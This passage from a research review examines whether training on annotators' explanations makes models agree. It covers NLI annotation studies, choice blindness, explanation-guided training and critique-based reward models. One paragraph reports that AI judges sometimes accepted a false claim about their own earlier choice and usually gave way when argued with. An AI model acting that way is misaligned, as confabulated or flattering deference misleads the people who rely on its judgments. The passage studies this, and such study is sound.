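| One in LiveNLI | Contradiction | Someone planning to write on a topic probably knows enough to have realistic hunches | Inference from outside knowledge |
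| One in LiveNLI, one in VariErr | Contradiction | The author offers evidence, so the hunches are or could be realistic | Inference from outside knowledge |

Five annotators noticed that the text didn't support the statement. Four of them concluded that the statement could be true or false, while the fifth called it false because it lacked support. They disagree about how to judge a statement the text doesn't address. The fifth annotator's explanation, "It wasn't stated that the hunches were not realistic", doesn't mention the rule that unsupported statements count as false. A model could learn that rule only by seeing which labels accompany such explanations.

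The three LiveNLI annotators who chose contradiction show the opposite pattern, since they agreed on the label but gave two kinds of reason. Models trained on their rationales might disagree on a new item. If the text described the author as careless and badly informed, an annotator who had relied on what authors usually know might switch labels, but one who treats every unsupported statement as false would not.

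A simpler item shows the same thing. The first sentence gives a man's phone number with the area code 202, and the second gives it with 555. All four VariErr annotators called this a contradiction because the numbers conflict. One LiveNLI annotator also chose contradiction, but acknowledged that the man could have several numbers, a possibility the others didn't mention, and judged it unlikely.

### Do shared reasons lead to shared labels?

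Hong and colleagues think of annotation as two steps, in which people first reason about an item and then pick a label. For each pair of annotators, they calculated one kappa for agreement on labels among items where the two gave the same kind of reason, and another for agreement on kinds of reason among items where the two gave the same label. The kappa for labels was higher in both datasets. They conclude that people who reason alike usually label alike, and that most variation arises in the reasoning.

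If that's right, it matters a great deal here, because most of the difference between annotators would then lie in their reasons. But the two kappas are hard to compare. There are eight kinds of reason and only three labels, and a finer category usually predicts a coarser one better than the reverse, as someone's city predicts their country. Reasons would therefore tend to predict labels better even if people picked the label first and then looked for a reason.

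The kappas also cover different sets of items, although both count as successes the items where a pair matched on both label and reason. Suppose, using the VariErr estimates, that a pair shares a label on 67 of 100 items and a kind of reason on 66, and that both match on 50 (an invented figure). The pair then agrees on the label for 76% of the items with matching reasons (50 of 66) and on the reason for 75% of the items with matching labels (50 of 67), so the two rates are almost equal.

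Correcting for chance with the rates in the table above gives agreement of 0.60 on labels and 0.67 on reasons, but the published agreement is higher on labels. The published result must therefore depend on details of the calculation, such as the mix of labels within each set of items or the treatment of partly overlapping reasons. Some kinds of reason nearly imply a label. Most explanations based on absence of mention support neutral, while those based on outside knowledge are spread fairly evenly over all three labels. Annotators also favour particular kinds of reason, so a mismatch in reasons can reflect how they explain their labels instead of a different rule for choosing them.

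An annotator can also keep a label but change the reason for it. Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge each of 225 statements twice, first against a photo caption and later against the photo itself. For 170 of the statements, the amount or pattern of disagreement changed. The researchers compared each annotator's two explanations for those statements, which gave 850 pairs. Annotators changed both the label and the reason in 414 pairs, kept both in 234, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157.

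When annotators kept their label and the researchers could classify the reason, about 40% of the reasons were new. This doesn't show that people's reasons are unstable, because the photo often gave annotators new evidence and the count leaves out the statements where disagreement stayed the same. But it does mean we can't identify an annotator's reason from their label, even when we know who the annotator is.

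Riedler and colleagues also asked annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, confidence averaged 5.4 when all five annotators agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so annotators who disagreed mostly weren't guessing.

### Agreement on contested values

Disagreements over abortion may not resemble disagreements over phone numbers and hunches. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for shared values on divisive subjects among a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

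GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant offered a rule or slogan, GPT-4 asked what good it protects, or about a time when the participant had acted on it. GPT-4 then summarised the answers in a "values card", a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. One card on the homework question, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Another, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models and the sense of achievement from disciplined action.

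A program merged cards that appeared to express the same value. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links.

Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants overwhelmingly agreed on which way the links should point. The graph contained only one small cycle, a set of links that leads back to its starting point. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the final position of their own value was fair. Participants who opened with ideological statements felt as well represented as the others.

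Some of this agreement is probably real. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure" to every story, and a population with sharply opposed values could have produced many more cycles. However, nearly every step of the procedure also pushes towards agreement:

- **The interview** replaces rules and political positions with personal concerns. "Abortion is murder" doesn't count as a value under the study's definition, so a direct clash between that position and its opposite never reaches the graph.
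- **The stories** present each change of values as progress. GPT-4 had instructions to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Telling some of the stories in reverse would show how much.
- **The links** record majorities. The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of the total, and ignored the links in the cycle.

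A published interview shows how a disagreement can disappear during the questioning. The participant first wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate the participant's own.

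GPT-4 replied that the card would only guide the chatbot's conversations with this participant. The participant objected again, GPT-4 repeated this, and the interview ended when the participant agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". But the study was meant to combine everyone's cards into a common guide for a model's behaviour, and the card as shown had no such restriction.

Participants could also think their value's position was fair, as 89% did, without agreeing with the values ranked above it, just as people can accept the result of a vote they lost.

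The study is also hard to apply to convergence because Klingefjord and colleagues didn't ask participants which reply the girl should receive, so nobody can compare their agreement on values with their agreement on verdicts. Participants who endorse the same card could still want different replies. They were also discussing how a chatbot should treat a person in difficulty, and people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may agree about that while disagreeing as strongly as ever about abortion.

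The cards may be easy to endorse because they are general. Participants shown a mix of cards judged 38.2% of those written for their own question wise to apply, and 38.3% of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are too broad to settle any particular case. Models trained on such cards would then share a vocabulary but could still reach different verdicts.

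### Do stated reasons cause verdicts?

The comparison so far assumes that the reasons people give are what led to their verdicts. If people produce reasons only after reaching a verdict, those reasons could look more alike than the actual causes of the verdicts. Wu describes a well-known example from Nisbett and Wilson's work in the 1970s, in which shoppers chose among four pairs of stockings without knowing they were identical. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position, and they talked instead about differences in the stockings.

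Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that the earlier article was hugely cited but that no active research programme had continued its work. Their own contribution was the choice blindness experiment. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original version in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

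Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said afterwards is counted. How similar the two faces were made no difference, but people who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps.

The explanations for swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, which suggests the original choice still influenced what they said. Johansson's dissertation, *Choice Blindness* (2006), includes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

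*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that forgetting alone is not enough to cause the effect. A more serious challenge is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs 30 times, and a computer swapped the result eight times.

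Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out most of the rest, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened more at swaps than at real choices, including swaps they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

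This experiment made swaps easier to notice than the original did, because it had more of them, showed each result for five seconds and used no card trick. On the first swap, only 24% of participants spoke up, which is closer to the 2005 figure. Participants who picked out swaps later may not have noticed them at the time, since anyone who remembered both pictures could work it out. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers explained anything. Together with the pupil measurements, this is strong evidence that many silent participants knew.

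Wu's study of people judging AI answers found signs of the same thing. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected to a swap, but nine of those 39 described the manipulation afterwards. Overall, 40% showed some awareness of it. Some justifications also matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one.

One participant wrote a justification that fitted only the wrong answer. The participant had picked an explanation that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page showed a rival answer that confused Lucifer with a planet, and the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

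How much we should trust ordinary annotators' reasons depends partly on whether the people who wrote such reasons were fooled or were going along with the experiment. If people usually know what they chose and invent reasons only when asked to defend something else, their everyday reasons deserve more trust than the 2005 result suggests.

Even so, people can know what they chose without knowing why. Nothing was swapped in the stockings experiment, so the objection about silent participants doesn't apply, and people still didn't mention the influence of position. Annotators may do something similar. If two moderators react differently to a speaker's politics but both cite the rules on insults to explain their decisions, their reasons will agree more than their verdicts. Models trained on those reasons would learn to write the same justifications but would still have to learn the political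 difference from the labels.

Researchers can ask for reasons in a way that makes the answers easier to check. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) asked annotators to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their label. Each mark is a prediction about the annotator's own behaviour, which a researcher could test by deleting the word and asking again how confident the annotator is.

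Replacing human annotators with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one and asked why. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models had first given only their choice, without reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Written reasons helped these models keep to their earlier verdict, but they seldom helped when the experimenter argued for the other answer. The typical model then gave way about 91% of the time.

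### What happens when people give or exchange reasons?

Asking for reasons can also change the verdicts. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) had people judge how relevant web pages were to a search and required a rationale for every judgment. A longer study of the same task, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues), analysed more than 10,000 judgments by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that judgments were more reliable when workers had to support them. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) used about 25,000 judgments of 5,000 pairs of pages and topics to study why crowd workers and experts disagree.

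Requiring annotators to explain their verdicts might make them read more carefully, or it might deter those who were clicking at random. Either effect would reduce disagreement caused by carelessness, but not disagreement between careful readers who hold different standards. When the task is judging relevance to a search, expert judgments provide a standard for checking annotators' answers. On a contested question, having to explain might even make each annotator apply their own standard more consistently.

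The labels in LiveNLI and VariErr come from people who knew they would have to explain them, which complicates any comparison between models trained on reasons and models trained on labels. If a researcher deletes the explanations and trains on the labels alone, those labels may already be more careful than labels from people who never had to explain anything. If the researcher collects bare labels separately instead, the two sets of models will differ in the verdicts they learn from as well as in whether they are trained on reasons.

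Annotators can also influence each other if they see each other's reasons. *Cicero* (2018) is a system designed to make labels more accurate by having crowd workers argue about an answer over several turns. That goal presupposes a correct answer. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) studied crowd workers who discussed cases they disagreed on, and distinguished disagreements that discussion could resolve from those it couldn't. This distinction fits the two sources of disagreement well. An argument can correct a misreading, but people who understand each other's reasons perfectly may still weigh them differently.

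Someone who changes their verdict hasn't necessarily found a better reason. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had people rate how plausible an answer was before and after reading a rationale written by a language model, and found that the rationales swayed their ratings. If annotators all read rationales from one such model, their verdicts could converge on the answers that model's rationales tend to support. Models trained on those annotators would then agree more often, even if developers trained them on the verdicts alone.

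## Do explanations make models trained on the same labels more alike?

Explanations make small image classifiers trained on the same labels much more alike. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri trained groups of ten networks on the same labelled pictures, with and without explanations, and counted how often two networks from a group gave the same verdict. This is the closest published measurement to a comparison between training on rationales and training on verdicts. All the labels and explanations for a task followed a single rule, so the experiment covers within-annotator disagreement, which is due to chance in training, but not differences between annotators.

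Each of the three tasks had two classes. The first task used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. The second used triangles that pointed up or down. The third used photographs of two bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which look alike except for beak size. The explanation was a mask over the part of the picture that determines the label, such as the tip of the fox's head or the bird's beak.

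### How the highlighted region enters training

An image network of this kind first turns a picture into a set of numbers, its features, and then turns the features into a verdict. Tao and Shokri added a *mapping layer* between these two parts and alternated between two stages of training:

1. The network classifies the whole picture, and training adjusts all its weights to reduce the error on the label.
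2. The network processes the picture again with everything outside the highlighted region masked out. Training then adjusts only the mapping layer, so that the features of the whole picture become more like those of the highlighted region.

The second stage rescales both sets of features to add up to 1 and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

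Here $p_k$ is the share of feature $k$ in the highlighted region and $q_k$ is its share in the whole picture after the mapping layer. The sum is zero when the two shares match. Over many rounds the mapping layer learns to filter out the rest of the picture, and the trained network works without a mask.

Tao and Shokri compared this with training on labels alone and with an older gradient method from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). The older method has one stage and adds a penalty to the label loss when the pixels that most affect the network's output don't match the explanation.

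| Pictures | Number in training | Agreement, labels only | Agreement, gradient method | Agreement, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat | 50 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Fox or cat | 100 | 58.9% | 47.0% | 92.4% |
| Fox or cat | 500 | 78.2% | 70.7% | 94.4% |
| Triangles | 50 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 94.9% |
| Birds | 60 | 58.4% | 75.3% | 87.0% |

Two networks guessing at random would agree about half the time, so with 50 drawings the labels alone did little to make the networks alike. Agreement rose with the number of drawings, as expected if more labels gradually rule out the wrong rules.

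The gradient method used the same explanations but lowered agreement in three of the five rows. With 500 drawings, its networks were more accurate than the labels-only ones (78.5% against 75.4%) but still agreed less. Tao and Shokri attribute this to the two parts of a combined loss, which can pull the weights in opposite directions. Whatever the cause, whether explanations increase agreement depends on how training uses them.

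### How much of the agreement is just accuracy?

Accurate models agree more often, whatever they learned from. Suppose two models each get a share $a$ of cases right, there are only two classes, and the models' mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two models whose mistakes are independent would have an expected agreement of 0.905 if both are 95% accurate and about 0.60 if both are 71.9% accurate. Explanations raised accuracy in every row of the table above, so agreement would have risen even if the networks' mistakes were independent.

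*Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called *error consistency*. It applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to whether each model gets each case right, and calculates the expected agreement from the two models' accuracies. A value of 0 means that the models' mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. Tao and Shokri don't report error consistency, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate.

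| Pictures | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, two stages | Expected agreement, labels only | Expected agreement, two stages | Error consistency, labels only | Error consistency, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 50 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 51.8% | 62.5% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Fox or cat, 100 | 62.1% | 79.9% | 52.9% | 67.9% | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Fox or cat, 500 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 62.9% | 78.0% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
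| Triangles, 50 | 72.6% | 83.9% | 60.2% | 73.0% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Birds, 60 | 68.4% | 86.0% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 0.04 | 0.46 |

These values are rough, because the accuracies are averages over 30 networks and the agreement figures are averages over 10. Error consistency rises in every row, so higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the increase in agreement, though in some rows it explains much of it. For the birds, the only real photographs, agreement rose by 29 points, of which the gain in accuracy would predict 19. With 500 drawings of foxes and cats, it would predict 15 of the 16 points. Error consistency still rises there because the more accurate networks had less room for agreement beyond what their accuracy would predict.

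Comparing networks with nearly equal accuracy seems cleaner. Networks trained on 500 drawings with labels alone averaged 75.4% accuracy, with 78.2% agreement among them. Networks trained on 50 drawings with explanations averaged 75.0% accuracy, with 92.7% agreement.

But accuracy varied much more in the labels-only group, with a standard deviation of 15 points compared with 3 in the other group. With two classes, a network that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time have to disagree on at least 30% of cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes the same point about the corrected measure, which can't be high when two models' accuracies are far apart.

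If accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, two networks picked at random will differ in accuracy by about 17 points on average. The labels-only networks disagreed on 21.8% of pictures, so unequal accuracy could account for most of that. The networks trained with explanations disagreed on 7.3% of pictures, and unequal accuracy would force only about 3 points of that disagreement.

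At this size, the labels-only networks seem to have disagreed mostly because some runs learned the rule well and others barely learned it. Explanations made the networks more alike by making training succeed more reliably. That is different from getting two competent models to interpret a hard case the same way, which is closer to what matters when annotators disagree.

### What else could explain the result?

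The two groups differed in learning rate as well as in explanations. Tao and Shokri tried several learning rates for their own method and settled on 0.001 for balanced data. They trained the labels-only networks at 0.01 and don't describe a similar search for them. A learning rate ten times higher can make training erratic, so it may account for some of the disagreement among the labels-only networks.

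Their own checks also show that the result depends heavily on the training procedure. When they kept the explanations and the mapping layer but trained on both losses at once, accuracy with 500 drawings was 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, nearly as large as with labels alone. The alternating version reached 87.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

Tao and Shokri found better evidence that the networks learned the intended rule by removing the bodies from the fox and cat drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. Networks trained on 50 drawings with explanations classified 77.2% of these correctly, compared with 58.7% for networks trained on labels alone. This test is needed because two models can make the same decision about the same input while relying on different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026)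 calls *decision-basis multiplicity*.

The larger obstacle is that the set-up favours convergence. The networks had two or three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and one further layer. They had no pretraining to give them a common default, and every mask pointed to the one correct rule. In the invented example with seven rules, reasons bring models together most in this case, where annotators share a rule and learners would otherwise guess. Copies of one pretrained language model probably start with much less accidental disagreement for reasons to remove.

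In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduced disagreement among equally accurate models without using explanations. One of their methods corrects training labels that no good model can predict, another uses a validation set to repair local biases, and a third reconciles pairs of models that disagree about a region of the data. A study of rationales would have to show that they reduce disagreement more than these simpler methods do before anyone could credit the content of the reasons.

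### Highlighted words and language models

The effect didn't appear reliably in the other direct test, which used pretrained language models. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, fine-tuned four small models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and NLI. They trained each model on each task with three random seeds, with and without a penalty that pushes the model's attention towards words people had highlighted. They expected the highlights to reduce differences between seeds on the same items, but they didn't always do so.

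Three seeds give only three pairs of models to compare, so this is weak evidence against an effect, though it is closer to the case of interest than the evidence from drawings of foxes. The training sets ranged from 4,000 to about 549,000 items, so the labels already carried a lot of information. Pretraining had also given the copies a common starting point, so explanations had less to add.

The effect on accuracy was also uneven. Average scores rose on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. For BERT, the oldest of the four, 83% of those improvements held up when Kamp and colleagues resampled the runs, but for GPT-Neo none did. The clearest gain was in BERT's ability to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its score rose by 14% on those topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones.

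For the hate speech data, Kamp and colleagues combined several people's highlights in two ways, keeping either every word that anyone had marked or only the words that everyone had marked. Keeping every marked word helped more in most cases. The words annotators disagreed about evidently contained something useful. But both versions pool the annotators before training, so neither shows what a model trained on one person's highlights would learn.

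Most research on highlights has measured only accuracy. Carton and colleagues tested the plain approach, in which one part of a model chooses words, a second part gives a verdict from those words, and the first part is trained to copy human highlights. Compared with an ordinary model trained on labels, this model was less accurate on MultiRC (67.0% versus 68.1%) and e-SNLI (87.8% versus 89.7%), but more accurate on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (90.7% versus 90.2%).

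The adjusted versions gained about 3 points on MultiRC and reached 90.1% on e-SNLI and 91.5% on FEVER. But those are the best of up to 72 variants, and the gain on e-SNLI wasn't statistically significant.

Carton and colleagues also looked at why highlights fail. On MultiRC, human highlights stopped being better than the full text once about 40% of the highlighted words were removed, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The model answered about a quarter of the items wrong from the highlights alone, although it answered 27% of those items correctly from the full text.

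A model trained on e-SNLI could also learn to recognise the label from the pattern of highlighting, because annotators had different instructions for each label. Models that learned this pattern might well agree, but not because they had learned anyone's reasoning.

Highlights seem more useful on unfamiliar data. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on short film reviews, then tested it on longer film reviews, restaurant reviews and product reviews. None of the 18 ways of using highlights significantly improved results on short film reviews. On the longer film reviews, one method raised accuracy from 89.8% to 95.8%, and another lowered it to 74.7%.

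The spread in accuracy between seeds followed the same pattern. On the longer film reviews, the standard deviation over three runs was 6.8 points without highlights, 1.2 points with the better method and 14.5 points with the worse one. Steadier accuracy removes one cause of disagreement, but Joshi and colleagues didn't compare the runs' verdicts item by item.

They also replaced the individual highlights with ready-made lists of emotional words. One method reached 95.8% accuracy on the longer film reviews with the lists and 95.5% with people's own highlights. The lists did worse on artificial tests of particular language skills, so they aren't a full substitute. Still, much of the gain on new reviews may come from showing the model which kind of word matters, a hint that would be the same from any annotator. If so, training on highlights could make models more alike without teaching them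 anything about the individual annotators.

### Free-text explanations

The e-SNLI dataset also contains written explanations, which in principle carry far more information than highlights, but some are hard to learn from. Carton and colleagues reprint an item about a dog catching a ball. One annotator sensibly noted that nothing indicates the dog is sitting down, but another wrote, "A dog can catch a ball by not to sitting down." Kamp and colleagues also cite work by Hase and Bansal in which highlights improved a fine-tuned model more than free text did.

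More recent studies usually have a language model write the explanations. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) uses the standard comparison, training one model on answers alone and another on rationales followed by answers, with all other settings equal. It compares the models' accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), but it doesn't compare separately trained models' verdicts with each other.

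Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language task and had Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model write about 252,000 rationales, giving it the correct label to explain each time. They then trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes in five ways and averaged the scores on five tasks over three random seeds.

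| What the model learns to produce | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, one shared loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, two losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Models trained to write the rationale first also did so during the test, while the others gave the label directly. Four of the five methods added rationales to the same labels, but only the method in the last row beat training on labels alone at every size.

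Shi and colleagues trace the failures to the length of rationales. Like the explanations in LiveNLI, the rationales are so much longer than the labels that they dominate the loss unless developers reweight it. The successful method averages the two parts separately and adds the results:

$$L = \text{mean loss per label token} + \text{mean loss per rationale token}$$

Results were best when the two parts had equal weight. At 7 billion parameters, putting the rationale after the label lowered performance by 12.1 points on commonsense reading comprehension, the task with the longest rationales, and by 0.4 to 3.3 points on the other four tasks.

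The gain also depended on model size. The successful method beat training on labels alone by 3.6 points in the smallest model and about 0.4 in the largest. On tasks absent from training, it raised the smallest model's reading comprehension score from 28.2 to 39.4 and the 7-billion model's from 80.8 to 81.4, though each of these figures comes from a single run.

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, but the formula for unrelated errors gives a rough estimate of how their accuracy gains could affect agreement. On two-class tasks, the smallest model's gain would raise expected agreement between two runs by nearly 4 points, and the largest model's by less than 1. If explanations make large models noticeably more alike, they must do so by making the models' mistakes overlap, which this study didn't measure.

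When a task has three or more labels, two models can both be wrong but give different answers. Error consistency, a measure of how alike two models are, still counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a version that distinguishes between different wrong answers and also uses the probabilities the models assign.

The rationales in this study also all came from a single language model explaining known answers. Such a model will write more uniformly than dozens of annotators, and it never has to justify a dissenting verdict. The results show how a model can learn from explanatory text while still learning to predict the label, but they don't show how rationales written by people who disagreed would affect the model.

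### Reward models trained on critiques

Researchers now also use human reasons to train reward models, which score or compare a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Some reward models write a short critique before choosing between two answers. With only two options, such a model will often pick the right answer for a bad reason, and training on verdicts rewards the bad reason too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with a small supply of human critiques. Their training data contain 60,000 pairs of answers, each with a label for the preferred answer, and 12,000 of the pairs (20%) also have a written human critique. From these critiques, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good assessment of a given pair should cover. A second helper checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With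 $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the three counts, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model then earns

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is malformed} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts. A good critique earns nothing if it supports the wrong verdict. When every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model gets one more try with the list of points and the errors marked, but without the answer. The helpers drop out after training.

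| Training | Average score, Qwen3-4B | Average score, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The scores are averages over seven benchmarks. Imitating the critiques directly made the smaller model worse, much as the plain methods did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. EnGRICH beat training on verdicts alone by about 3 points in both models.

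The gain depended on applying the human criteria to pairs that had no human critique. In one test on Gemma3-12B, Li and colleagues scored critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human ones and used only verdicts for the rest. The seven scores averaged 67.4, the same as for verdicts alone. So the human critiques were most useful as a source of general criteria that a helper model could apply to new pairs.

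Judging all 60,000 pairs by one set of criteria, drawn from everyone's critiques, could well make reward models more alike. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of critiques, but not whether two reward models trained this way agree with each other. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference labels and found that the variance of their scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, so there is plenty of variation for critiques to reduce. Some of that variation may be harmless, because a model that scores every answer higher by the same amount still prefers the same ones. A useful next experiment would train ten models with critiques and ten without, then compare how often the models in each group make the same choices.

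*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures how closely a reward model's reasons match human critiques, rather than another model's reasons. The ranking of models stayed much the same on creative writing data from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is some evidence that a model whose reasons are close to one group's tends to be close to another's, although the ranking could be stable even if the two groups gave different reasons.

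Criteria can also mislead. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had language models write their own checklists of yes-or-no questions for comparing two answers. GPT-5 rated each checklist, and the researchers then tested reward models on 300 difficult pairs that had at least one good checklist and one poor one.

| Criteria supplied | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
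| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good checklists could be expected to help, because the ratings depended partly on whether a checklist favoured the answer labelled as better. More importantly, the reward models also followed poor checklists, and did worse with them than with no criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a reward model to judge whether a checklist is helpful and to use it only if it is. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 58.3% with Tulu3-8B and 78.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for reward models trained on the same preferences without criteria.

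This study also measured accuracy. But if two reward models follow the same poor checklist, they may agree more often because it leads them to the same mistakes. Explanations would then make the models both more alike and less accurate, and measuring only accuracy would show only the drop in accuracy.

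## Do models trained on different annotators' explanations keep the annotators' differences?

Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter on the labels and explanations of each of VariErr's four annotators. The adapters learned distinct writing styles, but it is much less clear that they also learned the annotators' different verdicts. Unlike experiments with a single set of labels, this study can examine whether differences between annotators survive training. However, it has no labels-only comparison, so it can't show whether explanations preserved those differences better or worse than labels alone would have.

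### Four annotators with recognisable habits

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports that three of the annotators were Chinese master's students aged 22 to 25 and one was a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranges from 0.31 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues number the annotators from 0 to 3. Annotator 2 chose neutral more often than the others did, annotator 3 chose contradiction more often, and annotator 0 wrote the longest explanations.

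Before training anything, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the annotators apart. They turned each label and explanation into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and subtracted the part that matched the item:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot t)\,t$$

Here $v$ represents the label and explanation, $t$ represents the item, and both have length 1. The product $v \cdot t$ measures how closely their directions match. The subtraction removed most traces of the item. A linear model could explain 18% of the variation in the items' embeddings from $v$, but only 4.5% from $v'$.

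Single annotations were still hard to attribute. A classifier trained on half of the items identified the right annotator for 57.3% of annotations from the other half, compared with 25% by chance. Averaging several annotations by one person works better because the remaining content varies between items and cancels out, while the person's repeated habits remain. Accuracy rose to 85.3% with ten annotations and 96.4% with fifty.

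Chen and colleagues used a second dataset, R2, in which four annotators scored how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5, and explained each score. The dataset comes from a competition on learning from disagreement, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes that competition. These annotators were easier to recognise, and the classifier identified the right one for 87.8% of single annotations and for all groups of ten.

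### One adapter per annotator

The researchers trained adapters for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. On VariErr, they trained each adapter on one annotator's 251 to 282 examples to write a label and then an explanation, and tested how well it imitated that annotator on 100 new items. For comparison, they prompted the untrained models, with and without 50 of the annotator's examples, and trained one shared adapter on all the annotators' data, with each prompt identifying the annotator to imitate.

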